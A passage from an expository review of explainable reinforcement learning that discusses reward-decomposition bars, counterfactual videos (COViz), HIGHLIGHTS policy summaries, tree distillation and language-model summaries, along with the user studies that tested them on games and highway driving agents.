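The third term can be large even with a discount factor of 0.99. In an exaggerated example, the craft has a potential of −100. One action raises it to 0 immediately, and another leaves it at −100 for 50 steps before raising it to 0. In both cases, the potential then stays at 0 until the run ends. Lunar Lander's formula gives shaping values of 100 and 0.99⁵⁰ × 100 = 60.5, a difference of 39.5. The textbook formula would give the waiting craft an extra 1 on each of the 50 steps, which totals 39.5 after discounting and makes the two values equal.

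In this game, shaping is part of what the agent learns to maximise and can change which action is best, so the large shaping differences that Juozapaitis and colleagues found do not indicate a fault in the explanation. Their warning that shaping may distract the agent from the real task is justified. In a game with textbook shaping, a large difference would mean that the network had not learned its shaping values correctly. A developer could test for this by checking the difference for each shaping component, which should be close to zero if distance, speed and tilt each have their own potential.

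Rewriting a game's shaping in the textbook form, however, gives an agent with a negative potential a bonus for ending the run in any way, even a bad one, because the potential must be zero at the end. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross a grid with a line of lava. Shaping by straight-line distance to the goal more than doubled deaths in lava early in training, although stepping into lava was never the best choice.

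### What the bars leave out

Like a Q-value, a component value does not show when the rewards will arrive or how much chance is involved. A safety value of −2 could come from a scrape that is sure to happen, with a reward of −2, or from a 2 per cent chance of an immediate crash with a reward of −100. Most passengers would want to know which. Ruggeri and colleagues' forecasts, which are split by both time and reward type, would show when the rewards are expected, but they are also averages, so they would not show how much chance is involved.

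The bars also do not show which feature of the state matters. The expected loss from accidents is smaller if the car behind the lorry overtakes, but the cause could be the lorry's braking or a van too close behind. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that rewards alone are usually an incomplete explanation because they are not linked to the state variables. Its method adds the variables that trigger the reward. Like the minimal sufficient explanation, it has to balance completeness against length, since listing every cause would overwhelm the user.

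Sentences can supply some of this missing detail. *State2Explanation* (2023) has ready-made ones for Lunar Lander, which mention the craft's position, speed, tilt and legs. One sentence gives four reasons for firing the main engine, all of them benefits: it brings the craft nearer the centre, slows it, reduces its tilt and saves side-engine fuel. The fuel saving is a weak reason, because the penalty per step for firing the main engine is ten times that for a side engine. A minimal sufficient explanation would probably leave out the side-engine fuel, and it would include the main-engine fuel if that penalty was large enough to matter.

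A passenger also can't tell from the bars what the car will do next. It might pull back in after passing the lorry or stay out to pass more traffic, and the two plans could have similar component values. Saulières reviews a method by Rietz and colleagues that combines split rewards with a policy divided into sub-tasks, so it can explain the overall plan as well as the single action.

### How the division of the reward changes the explanation

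The minimal sufficient explanation depends on which rewards someone chose to name separately. The table shows three other ways to divide the reward of the car behind the lorry, each with a total difference of +3.

| Division | Differences | Reasons for overtaking | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Progress +5, safety +3, lane +1, fuel −5.5, comfort −0.5 | Progress, safety | Fuel |
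| Progress and fuel merged into "efficiency" | Safety +3, lane +1, efficiency −0.5, comfort −0.5 | Safety | Comfort |
| Progress split into "speed" and "arrival time" | Safety +3, speed +2.6, arrival time +2.4, lane +1, fuel −5.5, comfort −0.5 | Safety, speed, arrival time | Fuel, comfort |
| Safety split into "front collisions" and "side collisions" | Front collisions +7, progress +5, lane +1, fuel −5.5, side collisions −4, comfort −0.5 | Front collisions, progress | Fuel, side collisions |

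When progress and fuel are combined into one type, efficiency, they nearly cancel. The disadvantages then total only 1, and safety alone outweighs them. A passenger would conclude that the car overtook to be safe, and would not learn that it was burning much more fuel to get ahead. Efficiency and comfort tie as the critical disadvantage, and the program picks comfort only because Juozapaitis and colleagues break such ties alphabetically.

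Splitting progress has a different effect. Suppose the developer labels 52 per cent of every progress reward "speed" and the other 48 per cent "arrival time". The two new bars are always in the same proportion, so they contain no new information. But safety is now the largest advantage, and the explanation grows from three reasons to five. Safety and speed add up to 5.6, which does not exceed 6, so the explanation must also include arrival time. Without arrival time, the advantages still exceed the 5.5 for fuel, so comfort must be added to the disadvantages.

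Splitting safety, by contrast, reveals a trade-off the passenger may care about. Overtaking greatly reduces the expected loss from hitting the lorry but increases the expected loss from side collisions, and the original +3 was the net result. A developer who wants to avoid hiding a risk should therefore keep outcomes separate if they can move in opposite directions.

These changes don't affect what a drQ agent with a table of values learns to do, but they could change an HRA agent's behaviour too.

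*Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) proposes a way to choose the parts automatically. It notes that some divisions add up correctly but contain no more information than the undivided reward, as with speed and arrival time. Its method looks for parts that an agent can obtain independently of one another, and rules out parts that are always zero. This would exclude the 52–48 split, but the parts may still not match anything a passenger has a word for.

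Researchers have divided Lunar Lander's reward in at least three ways. Juozapaitis and colleagues used eight types. MacGlashan and colleagues used nine, because they counted the legs separately. Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version of the game for agents with several objectives, has only four: one for the outcome, one for all the shaping and two for fuel. Nobody could have used this version to see that speed and distance were the main shaping rewards behind the decision near the pad. Its outcome type is also ambiguous, because it combines +100 for landing with −100 for crashing. If we ignore the discount, a value of 20 could mean a 60 per cent chance of landing and a 40 per cent chance of crashing, or a 20 per cent chance of landing and an 80 per cent chance of still being in the air when time runs out.

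## Reward bars tested on non-experts, with saliency maps and with alternative outcomes

Two research teams have tested reward bars on people with no training in AI, both alone and together with a second kind of explanation. Anderson and colleagues added saliency maps, and a later team added short videos of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In both studies, the combination gave people the best overall understanding of the agent, though some found it too much to take in.

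### A game with four targets

Anderson and colleagues wrote their own strategy game because a commercial one allows so many actions that two observers may notice different things. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map, surrounded by forts, towns, cities and other tanks, some friendly and some hostile. At each decision it must attack one of the objects in the four quarters of the map. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for damage to itself or friendly objects. Its first attack in the study earned 21 points for damaging an enemy fort and 100 for destroying it. After destroying something, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health. The run ends when the tank is destroyed.

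The agent had six types of reward: damage and destruction, counted separately for enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. It used drSARSA to learn a component value for each type, with a separate small network for each. To make the saliency maps, a program altered one object at a time, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or changing the object's health by 30 per cent, and measured how much each component value changed.

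The researchers recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken a course in AI. Ninety-seven had played strategy games for at least ten hours. The researchers split all 124 into four groups of 30 to 32. A control group saw only the game, the score and the agent's choices. The second group also saw saliency maps, the third reward bars for each possible attack, and the fourth both. Everyone tried to predict the same 14 attacks and then described the agent in writing.

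### What participants wrote about the agent

A good description had to contain four ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies instead of friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. The group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005; a gap this large would appear about once in 200 experiments if the explanations made no difference). Neither explanation alone produced a significant gain over the control group.

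With the groups pooled, the 62 people who saw bars, with or without maps, scored significantly higher than the 62 who did not (p = 0.0123). The 61 who saw maps also did somewhat better than the rest, but the researchers call that result marginal (p = 0.0858). So there is fairly good evidence that bars help and weaker evidence that maps do. The researchers report no test of both explanations against bars alone, so the results don't show that bars are useless without maps.

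Some of the bars' advantage may come from how the tutorial introduced them. It described the bars as the agent's prediction of its future score, so a participant could earn a quarter of the marks by remembering that description. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen bars.

The researchers also looked at subtler remarks. Thirteen people mentioned that the agent cares about its future score, and nine of them had seen bars. Fifteen noticed that it behaves differently when it is about to die, and ten of them had seen maps. About half of all participants saw each explanation, so splits like these would often arise by chance. But all eight people who noticed that the agent had a groundless fear of hitting its friends had seen bars, which would happen by chance only about once in 250 times. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because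 the researchers picked these kinds of remark from the 18 they had coded.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same experiment further, checking whether experience with strategy games mattered. In the control group, experienced players tended to write better descriptions (a correlation of 0.44). The correlation was −0.02 among people who saw only bars and −0.19 among those who saw both explanations. Perhaps the bars gave inexperienced players some of what experienced players already knew. But only 27 participants lacked that experience, so each group included just a handful of them.

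### Where the fear of hitting friends came from

After training, the agent appeared never to attack a friend unless it had no other target. Yet its component values for damage to friends were often strongly negative even when it was attacking an enemy. The researchers called this paranoia and traced it to drSARSA, which learns values for an agent that still makes random exploratory moves, some of which hit friends.

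Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose one move in ten is random, half the objects on every map are friends, and hitting a friend costs 100 points. Each later decision then has an expected loss of 0.1 × ½ × 100 = 5. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.9, so for a tank that will live to make three more decisions, the value for damage to friends is

−5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = −12.2.

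For a tank that will make only one more decision, the value is −4.5. If exploration is off and there is always an enemy to attack, the correct value is 0 in both cases.

The error therefore grows the longer the tank survives, and it could change the agent's choices. In this example, it makes an attack that will soon get the tank killed look 7.7 points better than it should, compared with a safer attack. The participant with the highest score had noticed something similar, writing that by the third decision the agent put a positive value on its own destruction because it gave so much weight to future harm to its allies.

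The bars showed that the agent expected a loss, but not why. One participant guessed that the agent expected this because it might face a map with only friendly forts, which would force it to attack a friend. This was a sensible guess, but the bars look the same whether the expected loss comes from a forced attack or a random one. The researchers had to examine the training method to find the cause. drQ assumes that the agent takes the greedy action at every later step, so it would have removed the part of the expected loss that came from random moves.

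### Predicting the next attack

Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved with practice. At four of the 14 decisions, at least three-quarters of the control group predicted correctly with no explanation. At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. At one of these, everyone who had seen only bars was wrong, but a few people who had also seen maps were right. One of them reasoned that the agent was protecting its own health. Only the maps showed how much the agent's health affected its choice.

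Bars were most useful when the map included an enemy tank. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy, but most people expected it to attack the tank, either because the tank was weak or because it threatened a friendly city. At one such decision, 77 per cent of participants predicted wrongly, and 68 per cent of those who were right had seen bars. At all three decisions with an enemy tank, the two groups that saw bars predicted better than the two that did not. None of the six reward types was for enemy tanks, which may be why the agent mostly ignored them. A participant who had studied the bars could see that the points came from forts.

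The 2020 paper also examined the reasons people gave for their predictions. Many people who had seen bars imagined the next chart and picked the target they thought would have the tallest bars. Over the 14 decisions, people with bars alone did this 3.5 times on average and people with both explanations 3.3 times, while people with maps alone imagined the next explanation only once. But people with bars alone also referred to the current state of the game less often than the control group, 9.1 times compared with 11.6.

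This way of reasoning did not reliably help. The group with maps alone had the highest accuracy at five decisions, as many as the two groups with bars combined. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people may have spent too much of their limited time on the charts and too little on the game.

### The cost of showing everything

With four possible attacks and six types of reward, the screen had 24 bars, and the program computed five saliency maps for each. At three decisions, people who saw both explanations had the lowest accuracy of any group, and the control group had the highest. The researchers attribute this to overload, and some participants complained that they couldn't find the main reason among so many maps and bars.

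In one of their examples, a wrong prediction may reveal little about how well the participant understood the agent. At the sixth decision, a member of the control group correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant who had seen both explanations wrongly expected it to prefer enemies with more health. But by the researchers' own marking scheme, the agent generally does prefer healthier targets. The control participant's rule usually fails, and it gave the right answer here only because this decision was an exception.

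The timing data are stronger evidence of overload. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times (about 4 per cent of its decisions), compared with 10 times in the other three groups together (less than 1 per cent). At every decision, the extra time this group took over the control group was also greater than the extra times for bars alone and maps alone added together.

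In 2020, the researchers reported similar results from a standard workload questionnaire. People who saw bars rated the task as more mentally demanding than people who saw only maps (p = 0.007). Those who saw both felt more pressed for time than the sum of the two separate effects would predict (p = 0.015). However, the group with both had four rows of saliency maps, while the group with only maps had one. Some of the extra burden could therefore come from the number of maps rather than from combining two kinds of explanation. This difference also makes it harder to say why the group with both wrote the best descriptions.

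### Showing the path the agent did not take

Reward bars give the value of an alternative action, but a user may not be able to picture what the agent would have done after taking it. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, propose showing it. Their method, COViz, needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. In each state of a run, the program

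1. finds the greedy action and the action with the second-highest Q-value;
2. forces the agent to take the second-best action, then lets it follow its usual policy for a few more steps, and records the path;
3. returns to the original state, takes the greedy action and continues the run.

The user sees both paths in one video. In the highway simulation, the agent's car is green, and a red rectangle that starts around it shows where the car would have gone if the agent had taken its second-best action. Amitai and colleagues chose that action because it is the most likely alternative, but a user could choose another. They showed seven steps. A shorter video might end before the paths separated, and in a longer one, later events would influence the paths more than the original choice would.

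A run contains many decisions, so the program also needs a way to choose which to show. COViz compares the last states of the two paths:

importance = |V(last state, chosen path) − V(last state, alternative path)|

where V is the agent's own estimate of the future reward from a state. A high score means that the forced action left the agent in a much better or worse position. The score omits any reward collected on the way, so it can miss a decision that earns a lot immediately but leaves the car in much the same position afterwards.

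### Bars and videos compared

The researchers tested COViz with three highway agents that earned different amounts for changing lanes, driving fast and using the right-most lane. One had the same rewards as the Fast and Furious car. For each agent, participants saw explanations of four decisions and then judged, for each pair of reward types, which one the agent prioritized. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023), an earlier account of the work, adds that participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent, so a random guess among the three answers would be right about a third of the time.

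In the first study, each of the 115 participants saw only one kind of explanation. In the second, each of the 49 participants saw all three main kinds, with a different agent for each kind.

| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of the agent's behaviour only | 0.31 | Not tested |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

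In both studies, combining reward bars with COViz was significantly better than either explanation alone (p < 0.001), and bars and COViz did not differ significantly from each other. People who saw only clips did no better than guessing, and those who saw the combination still got more than a third of the comparisons wrong.

The question was harder than it sounds because the length of a bar depends on how often the agent expects a reward as well as how much the reward is worth. For example, suppose the agent that earned 8 for the right-most lane and 3 for changing lanes starts in the left-most of four lanes, moves right three times, and the run ends on arrival. With a discount factor of 0.9, its component value is 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13 for changing lanes and 0.81 × 8 = 6.48 for the right-most lane. Someone who saw only the bars might conclude that the agent prioritizes changing lanes, but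 someone who had also watched the video would know that the longer bar covers three lane changes and the shorter one a single arrival. In the first study, the combination produced its largest gain for this agent, which the researchers call tricky because its lane changes and its use of the right-most lane occur together.

The size of the gain is uncertain for two reasons. In the second study, participants always saw the combination last, after practising on two agents, although the first study avoided this problem and found almost the same accuracy. In both studies, going by the researchers' description, people who saw only bars apparently saw them just for the chosen action, while people who saw the combination also had bars for the alternative. The extra bars make a reward difference explanation possible, and some of the gain might have come from that rather than from the video.

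Participants liked the combination less than its results would suggest. In the second study, 57 per cent ranked COViz first and 53 per cent ranked the combination last. One participant called the combination too confusing, though another found it more instructive to see the values and then watch the video. Average satisfaction hardly differed between the explanations. In the first study it was highest, at 5.4 out of 7, for the clips alone, which were the least useful. Ratings were a poor guide to usefulness, as in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment.

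### When one forced action changes nothing

COViz works poorly for decisions that the agent can easily reverse. In the earlier highway example, the car is behind a slow lorry and the agent would move left. If COViz forces the car to hold its lane for one step, the agent may move left on the next. After seven steps, the actual and alternative cars would then be in the same lane, one slightly behind the other, and the video would show almost no difference between the two outcomes.

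Amitai and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried choosing decisions by the gap in Q-value between the best action and another. In the states with the largest gaps, the agents had such a strong incentive to return to their original course that the two paths were nearly identical. The last-state measure avoids most of these cases because it gives a low score to paths that end in similar positions. But it can't help a user who asks about a particular reversible decision. The user may wrongly conclude that the agent had no real preference.

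The researchers also repeated the main study with decisions drawn at random from the agents' runs. When the decision was informative, bars, videos and the combination of the two all helped, with no significant difference between them. When the decision was uninformative, participants who saw only bars or only videos were less accurate than a coin toss, and only those who saw the combination did better.

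One remedy is to make the agent depart from its policy for longer. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) does this by combining the agent's Q-values with a second set that favours the action the user asked about. The developer chooses how strongly the second set favours that action and for how many states. If the user asks why the car didn't stay in its lane, the program can keep it there long enough for the consequences to appear. However, the longer the forced behaviour lasts, the less the video shows of what the agent would do on its own.

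Longer alternatives can also be harder to learn from. *ACTER* (2024) showed non-experts car crashes in a highway simulation, together with alternative sequences of actions. These explanations did not help them diagnose or correct the failures. The paper notes that participants had to reason about a long chain of events, whereas most earlier studies asked about one state at a time. The task also differed from that in the COViz studies, where participants judged what an agent valued and did not have to correct its behaviour.

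In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) took recorded runs of Lunar Lander and forced a different action at each state in turn. For a run that their own measure had ranked highly, the alternatives consistently earned less reward than the agent's own choices. For a run picked by the usual gap in Q-values, some alternatives earned more. The second kind of run doesn't justify the agent's choices, but it could help a developer find mistakes. The researchers did not test the comparisons on users.

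COViz also depends on the agent choosing from a short list of actions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles actions that can take any value in a range, such as a dose or an engine's thrust, by searching for alternatives as close as possible to what the agent did.

### "Why" and "what if"

Septon, Amitai and Amir describe reward bars as an answer to "why?" and the alternative path as an answer to "what if?". Their studies support giving users both, at least when the user wants to know what an agent values. Anderson and colleagues' experiment can't confirm this directly, because it combined the bars with saliency maps rather than alternative paths. But it does show, in a different game, that people given both bars and saliency maps could describe an agent better than people given neither. It also suggests that bars need to be combined with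 another kind of explanation. The bars helped people see which rewards the agent was pursuing, but left out facts about the game, such as the agent's concern for its own health, that people needed for some predictions.

In the strategy game, people who saw everything were slower and made the worst predictions at some decisions, whereas in the highway studies, people who saw the combination were the most accurate. Amitai and colleagues interpret this highway result as a sign that the combination did not impose an excessive load. However, they did not measure workload, and they suggest mental overload as the reason so many participants ranked the combination last. Their results show that the load did not cancel out the benefit, but they do not show that the load was small.

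Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. The highway agents had three types of reward, so comparing two actions took only six bars and a short video, compared with 24 bars and several rows of maps in the strategy game. The highway participants could also look back at the explanations while they answered. In the strategy game, people had a time limit and had to predict each attack before they saw its explanation, using what they remembered from earlier decisions. A second explanation may well help until the screen becomes crowded, but nobody has varied the number of bars while keeping the agent and the task the same.

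In a user study, *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compared complete descriptions of a policy with shorter ones that gave only the contrast with another policy. When the complete descriptions were of a reasonable size, people often preferred them and never did worse with them. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations on Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings by trial and error. Participants reported less mental demand with explanations than without, but they had done the task without explanations first, so practice may have helped.

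Both teams suggest letting users control how much of the explanation they see. Anderson and colleagues recommend explanations on demand because the control group needed no help with the easy decisions. Amitai and colleagues propose revealing the information in stages. For example, a passenger could first see the two paths and open the reward bars only if the reason for the choice was still unclear.

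The strategy-game researchers, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, later concluded that the amount of information was only part of the problem. In *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, they argue that participants also had to work out how to study the agent while trying to understand it. They therefore adapted a review procedure from the US Army. At regular points in a game, the user writes down what should happen next, watches what happens, studies the explanation, and then records why the agent acted as it did and what the agent should change.

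Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the procedure with people who knew strategy games. Everyone had the same explanations, but only one group followed the review steps. Its members reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 in the other group, and a larger share of their reports were correct. They were also almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. The experiment did not test reward bars, because its explanations were diagrams of the agent's search through possible future moves. But a developer could add the same review questions to a display of bars without changing the agent or the chart.

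## Global explanations: showing selected behaviour, alone and with reward bars

Reward bars and COViz videos explain one decision at a time, so someone has to choose which decisions to explain. In the strategy game, the researchers gave every participant the same 14 decisions. In the highway studies, a program picked four for each agent. What a user learns about an agent's general behaviour depends on which decisions are chosen. A policy summary shows the user a few states or short clips, chosen to reveal as much as possible about the policy.

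### Why local explanations do not add up to a picture of the policy

The reward bars for the car behind the lorry show what its agent expects from overtaking there. They don't show what the car would do on an empty road, or if a van pulled out in front of it. The user could ask for more explanations, but the agent has too many possible states for anyone to read an explanation of each one, so the user's understanding of the policy is always based on a sample.

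A random sample of states consists mostly of uneventful moments. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Suppose one highway state in 200 involves a serious risk of a collision. A user who reads the reward bars for eight states drawn at random has only a 4 per cent chance of seeing such a state (1 − 0.995⁸ ≈ 0.04). Even if all eight explanations are accurate, the user could conclude that safety hardly affects the agent's choices, because the safety bars are nearly the same for every action on a clear road.

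Some patterns also appear only over many steps. Each lane change may have a sensible explanation, while the habit of weaving through traffic shows only in the sequence. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) similarly argues that explanations of single actions can be informative in critical states but may still fail to convey the overall strategy.

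The choice of states also affects experiments on local explanations. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, wanted to separate the effects of local and global information. They could not include a group that saw only local explanations, because each local explanation is tied to a particular state and someone has to choose which states to show. In a shorter account of the work, Huber and colleagues note that other studies of local explanations make this choice without testing it, though it may substantially affect what participants understand.

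### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses its clips

Amir and Amir's program, HIGHLIGHTS, looks for states where the choice of action makes a large difference. It gives each state s an importance score, the gap between the best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

This is the same subtraction that measured how much was at stake for the swerving car. Huber and colleagues later used the gap between the best and second-best Q-values instead. The two scores can disagree, as these invented states with three actions each show:

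| State | Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 10, 9.8, 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Lorry ahead, one way round | 10, 2, −8 | 18 | 8 |
| Lorry ahead, two ways round | 10, 9.9, −8 | 18 | 0.1 |

The greedy action is worth 10 in all three states, so its Q-value alone would not distinguish them. On the open road, any action will do, and both scores are low. When there is one way round the lorry, both scores are high. When there are two ways round, the agent must avoid the worst action but has little reason to choose between the others, and the state is important only by the first score.

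To build a summary of k clips, the program

1. runs the trained agent and calculates the score of each state it reaches;
2. adds the state to the summary if there are fewer than k clips so far, or if its score is higher than the lowest score in the summary, in which case the new clip replaces the lowest-scoring one;
3. saves the steps before and after the state, so that the viewer can see how the situation arose and what followed;
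4. ignores the next few steps to prevent overlapping clips, then carries on until it has completed a set number of runs.

Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 steps from 50 runs. Each clip contained 29 steps before the important state and ten after it, and the program ignored the 50 steps after each state it added. Ignoring these steps makes the method quick, but it can miss the most important moment. If the program adds a state with a score of 5 and a state with a score of 18 comes 20 steps later, it ignores the second state, and the clip ends before reaching it. Huber and colleagues avoided the problem by recording 10,000 steps and then sorting them.

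Important states often resemble each other, so a summary can fill up with clips of the same kind of near miss. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, instead of the one with the lowest score. Suppose a two-clip summary contains a lorry scene scoring 17 and a merging van scoring 12, and the agent then meets a nearly identical lorry scene scoring 18. The basic program would drop the van and keep both lorry scenes. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV replaces the old lorry scene with the new one and keeps the van.

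The variant needs a measure of similarity between states. For Atari screens, Huber and colleagues used the distance between raw pixel values. They compared 1,000 random states with each other to find the typical distance, and rejected any candidate unusually close to a state in the summary or its surrounding clip. They set the cut-off by eye, at the level where they no longer saw obvious duplicates.

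A developer can use HIGHLIGHTS on a scalar-reward DQN without retraining it, because HIGHLIGHTS scores states using only total Q-values, which the network already computes. The scale of the rewards doesn't affect which states HIGHLIGHTS selects, because it changes every score in the same proportion.

For the same reason, the summary shows what the agent does but not why. The user sees the car move left around the lorry and knows that the program rated the moment as important. But the score of 18 doesn't show whether the other actions risked a crash or merely lost reward for speed. The two swerving cars with identical Q-values would get the same score, and their clips could look alike, even though one swerved to reach the goal and the other to avoid a crash.

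### What the clips helped people judge

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Ms. Pac-Man agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. The agents calculated their Q-values from seven features of the game, without a deep network. Participants watched summaries of two agents, with the score hidden, and chose which one should play for them. They earned a 10-cent bonus each time they chose the better player.

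In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, clips drawn at random, and clips from the start of play. The odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so someone who was right half the time with random clips would be right about 70 per cent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The opening clips were especially misleading when the best agent played against the worst, probably because the best agent took more risks early on.

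In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again beat random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat the basic version only in the hardest comparison, between the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. Participants often explained their choice by saying that a ghost caught the weaker agent in its summary, or that the other agent ate ghosts in its own.

Participants' confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. In one comparison in the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS made people significantly more accurate than random clips did, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers can't tell what a short summary has left out.

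These experiments show that well-chosen clips help people judge how well an agent plays. They did not test whether viewers could say what the agent was trying to achieve, and they used agents whose Q-values were good enough to pick out the important states. If an agent has never learned that lorries are dangerous, its Q-values when it is driving behind one might be nearly equal, such as 10, 9.8 and 9.5, and the program would leave that state out, as it would open road. A summary can therefore omit the situations where the agent is most likely to fail. Amir and Amir recognise this problem and propose combining the scores of several agents.

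They also warn that viewers may give too much weight to particular events. Five clips of narrow escapes in a row make an agent look reckless, even if it has only one such escape in a thousand miles. A developer could print beside each clip how often the agent meets a similar situation.

The best states to show a developer comparing two agents may be those where the agents act differently. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) tested this idea on agents that had changed in response to a user's feedback. Participants tended to assume that their feedback had improved the agent. They judged the change more accurately when they saw the old and new versions side by side in situations chosen for a clear contrast. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) instead lets users ask about a kind of behaviour and see clips of it.

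Clips are also only useful when the agent's behaviour can be shown visually. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes summaries as useful for visual tasks but unsuitable for others, such as personal assistants.

### Putting the pattern into words

A viewer of clips still has to work out what they have in common. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) used a language model to do this. Their program, SySLLM, describes each observation and action from a set of recorded runs in plain words. It then gives the descriptions and rewards to GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, to summarise the policy. One summary described an agent with a narrow field of view following the right-hand wall until it met an obstacle.

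Of the 192 people in their user study, 75.5 per cent preferred the written summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. When participants had to match a summary to one of three agents, they did better than chance with both formats, with no significant difference between the two. An earlier version of the work, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), gives p-values between 0.31 and 0.41 for the three questions, so differences of that size would often arise by chance if the formats were equally effective.

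Some participants liked the text because they thought it explained why the agent acted as it did. But the language model was given only descriptions of behaviour and rewards, without the agent's Q-values, so it had to infer any reasons from behaviour, much as a viewer would. Milani and colleagues caution that such plausible explanations can raise people's trust even when they have no connection to how the agent decides.

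The summaries were fairly accurate. Experts in reinforcement learning watched two minutes of each agent's play and then marked the points in its summary, giving half a mark for a partial match. On average, the summaries earned 84 per cent of the available marks. Every expert rejected the claim that an agent frequently checked for walls in its path.

### Copying the policy into a tree or a set of rules

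Clips show examples of an agent's behaviour but not the rule behind it. To get an explicit rule, a developer can record the states the agent meets and the actions it takes, then train a simpler model, such as a decision tree or a short program, to choose the same actions. The rule then describes the simpler model, which is only a copy of the agent.

VIPER, the tree-fitting method that concentrates on states where mistakes do the most harm, scores each state s by V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the value of following the policy from s. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, V(s) equals that Q-value, so VIPER selects training data for its trees with the same score that HIGHLIGHTS uses to select clips for people. PIRL, another method that Milani and colleagues describe, searches through readable programs for one whose outputs are close to the network's.

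A tree for the highway agent might contain the rule "if the gap ahead is under 20 metres and the left lane is clear, move left". The user can apply this rule to situations that no clip has shown. However, it gives only the conditions for moving left, not what the agent expects to gain by it. Two cars could have the same tree even if one moves left for speed and the other for safety.

The copy may also be wrong. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), trees copied from agents in a simulated search-and-rescue mission were 83 to 100 per cent accurate, depending on the agent and its behaviour. If a tree matches 83 per cent of an agent's actions and its mistakes are independent, it has only about a 15 per cent chance of matching ten in a row. A user who relies on it to predict a manoeuvre of that length would usually get at least one action wrong.

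A larger tree can be more accurate but takes longer to read. A tree three yes-or-no questions deep has up to eight endings, and one ten questions deep has up to 1,024. Trees also usually test one variable at a time, which makes some rules hard to represent. For example, a driver might brake whenever the gap in metres is less than twice the speed in metres per second. To copy this rule, a tree needs a series of steps such as "speed above 20 and gap under 40" and "speed above 25 and gap under 50".

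The tree's variables also have to mean something to the reader. The highway agent's 25 numbers describe vehicles, so a question about one of them can make sense. But an Atari agent's input is a stack of screens, and a question about the brightness of one pixel explains nothing. Even a readable tree is built only from the states in the recorded runs, so it may fail in new situations, as Milani and colleagues note.

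### Summarising several agents at once

When several agents work together, a separate summary of each can hide how they cooperate. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) summarise a run by a team whose agents each have their own policy and see only their own surroundings. They use one diagram to show which agents did each task and which tasks had to come first.

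Suppose robot 1 clears some rubble and robot 2 puts out a fire, and then both lift a victim. The program goes through each robot's record, makes one box per task, labels it with the robots that took part, and draws an arrow from each robot's task to its next. Then it deletes any arrow that a longer path makes redundant. In this example, arrows run from the rubble and the fire to the victim, but none connects the rubble and the fire, because neither robot's record shows which came first. Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram preserves every robot's sequence of tasks and never contradicts one.

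For nine agents and seven tasks, the new method's diagrams had eight boxes and about eight arrows on average, while separate graphs for each agent had 534 boxes in total. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because each diagram covers a single run and the graphs covered 100 runs, for which the new method produced 100 different diagrams.

In one study, 20 participants saw the three most frequent plans from 100 runs, with the likelihood of each. They answered an average of 4.25 out of six questions correctly, compared with 3.1 when they saw a separate graph for each agent. They rated the plan diagrams higher than the graphs on completeness, but not significantly higher on understanding, satisfaction or trust.

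The agents were not DQNs, but the program could also summarise a team of DQNs because it needs only the order in which each agent completed its tasks. Its summaries, like the others, leave out what the agents expected to gain. Boggess and colleagues add answers to questions such as why two robots did not do a task. These answers give the missing conditions, for example that another task may have to come first.

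### Summaries with saliency maps

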